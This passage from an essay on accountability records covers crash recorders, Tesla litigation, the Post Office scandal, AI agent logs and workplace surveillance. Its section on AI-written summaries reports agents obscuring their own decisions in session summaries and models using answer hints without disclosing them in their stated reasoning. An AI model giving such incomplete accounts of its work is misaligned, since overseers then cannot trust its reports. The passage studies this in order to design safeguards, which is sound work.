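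The lane-keeping recorder partly corrects this imbalance because it must record why the system required the driver to take over. It also records the software version, which lets investigators connect a crash to that version's tests and known faults if the developer kept those records. A developer could also keep a dated list of the hazards it considered, the safeguards it rejected and who approved each decision. Such a list would have required Uber to write down why it added a one-second pause before braking.

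Companies may write such lists less candidly if they expect a plaintiff's lawyer to read them. A regulator could require certain entries but couldn't ensure that they were honest. The lists also leave out dangers that nobody considered, and overlooking those may be the developer's worst mistake.

### Records held by an interested party

Tesla and the Post Office both had better access to the evidence than the people who needed it. Bloom found no bad faith in Tesla's failure to produce the snapshot, but if the police had thrown the computers away, the effect on the family would have been the same as if Tesla had acted in bad faith. Courts can penalise a company that withholds data, but usually only after somebody proves that the data exists. CleanTechnica (2025) describes a different Florida case in which a judge found that Tesla had deliberately disregarded two orders to produce records.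 The company handed over 123,000 pages of testing documents and other material more than a year and a half after the second order.

Standard ports and published instructions reduce this problem for the lane-keeping recorder, since an investigator can read it without the manufacturer's help. The independent storage and patients' copies that Fairweather and colleagues propose would reduce it for a hospital. Sub-postmasters would have had a much better chance of proving that somebody else had altered their accounts if they had had their own copy of each day's transactions and a list of changes made remotely.

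These measures protect only what the system records, and the developer normally decides what it records. Outsiders can also lose access to data. The hacker in *Benavides* told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the same data from a new crash. Tighter security makes tampering harder but leaves outsiders more dependent on the company.

### Summaries written by AI

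AI agents produce such long logs that people are tempted to have an AI system summarise them. In the nuclear software project that tried the human-as-author rule, Bhave and colleagues had agents write readable summaries of their own sessions. The summaries "abbreviated or obscured" how the agents had made decisions. A reviewer who read only the summary might not learn that an agent had tried and abandoned another approach, or that the programmer had corrected the agent.

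Bhave and colleagues suggest instructing the agent to preserve important decisions and prompts. But they also found that agents neglected written instructions in long sessions, so for the raw logs they recommend a small program, outside the agent's control, that copies the complete session log into the project's records whenever somebody submits a change. Raw logs take up a lot of storage, so the project could keep recent ones in full and compress or simplify older ones. Simplifying them could bring back the original problem, though, because developers may not discover a fault until long afterwards.

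A complete log doesn't show everything that influenced an agent. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave language models test questions with hints to the answers. The models often used a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Investigators can rely on a raw log to find out which commands an agent ran and what it read, but they should be more cautious about the agent's stated reasons.

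### Surveillance of workers

All of these improvements involve recording more about people at work. A log showing that a nurse had only two minutes per patient can clear the nurse of blame, but a manager can also use it to see which nurse takes the longest breaks. In 2020 Barclays tested software in its London headquarters that tracked how long employees spent at their desks and sent messages to those it classed as not active enough. Staff objected, and the bank stopped managers from seeing individual results. Session logs raise a similar problem. The nuclear project is open source, so anybody can read its developers' published logs, including questions they might have been embarrassed to ask a colleague.

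Surveillance can also make the record less reliable. If managers rank caseworkers by speed or by how often they override the system, caseworkers will produce the numbers managers want, as naviHealth's coordinators had reason to do. The log would then be least reliable for decisions where the employer had applied the most pressure.

A deployer can lock individual records and open them only after a complaint or an accident, while using averages to check whether workloads are reasonable. It can also bar managers from using the records to assess productivity, and give workers access to their own. Under Regulation 157, a country can require that certain crash data omit the date, the time and anything that identifies the car or its owner. But a record that nobody can link to a driver is of little use for deciding whether that driver was at fault. Deleting records early also protects privacy, but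 a patient may need them years later.

The hardest limitation to fix is that the employer usually runs the system that is supposed to restrain it. An employer that promises not to use review times against its staff can change its mind, and staff may have no way of knowing. A union or a regulator could control access to individual records, which would make the promise more credible but slow urgent investigations. Workers have more reason to accept detailed logging if it also covers their managers, including who set the workload, who asked for it to change and what answer they received.
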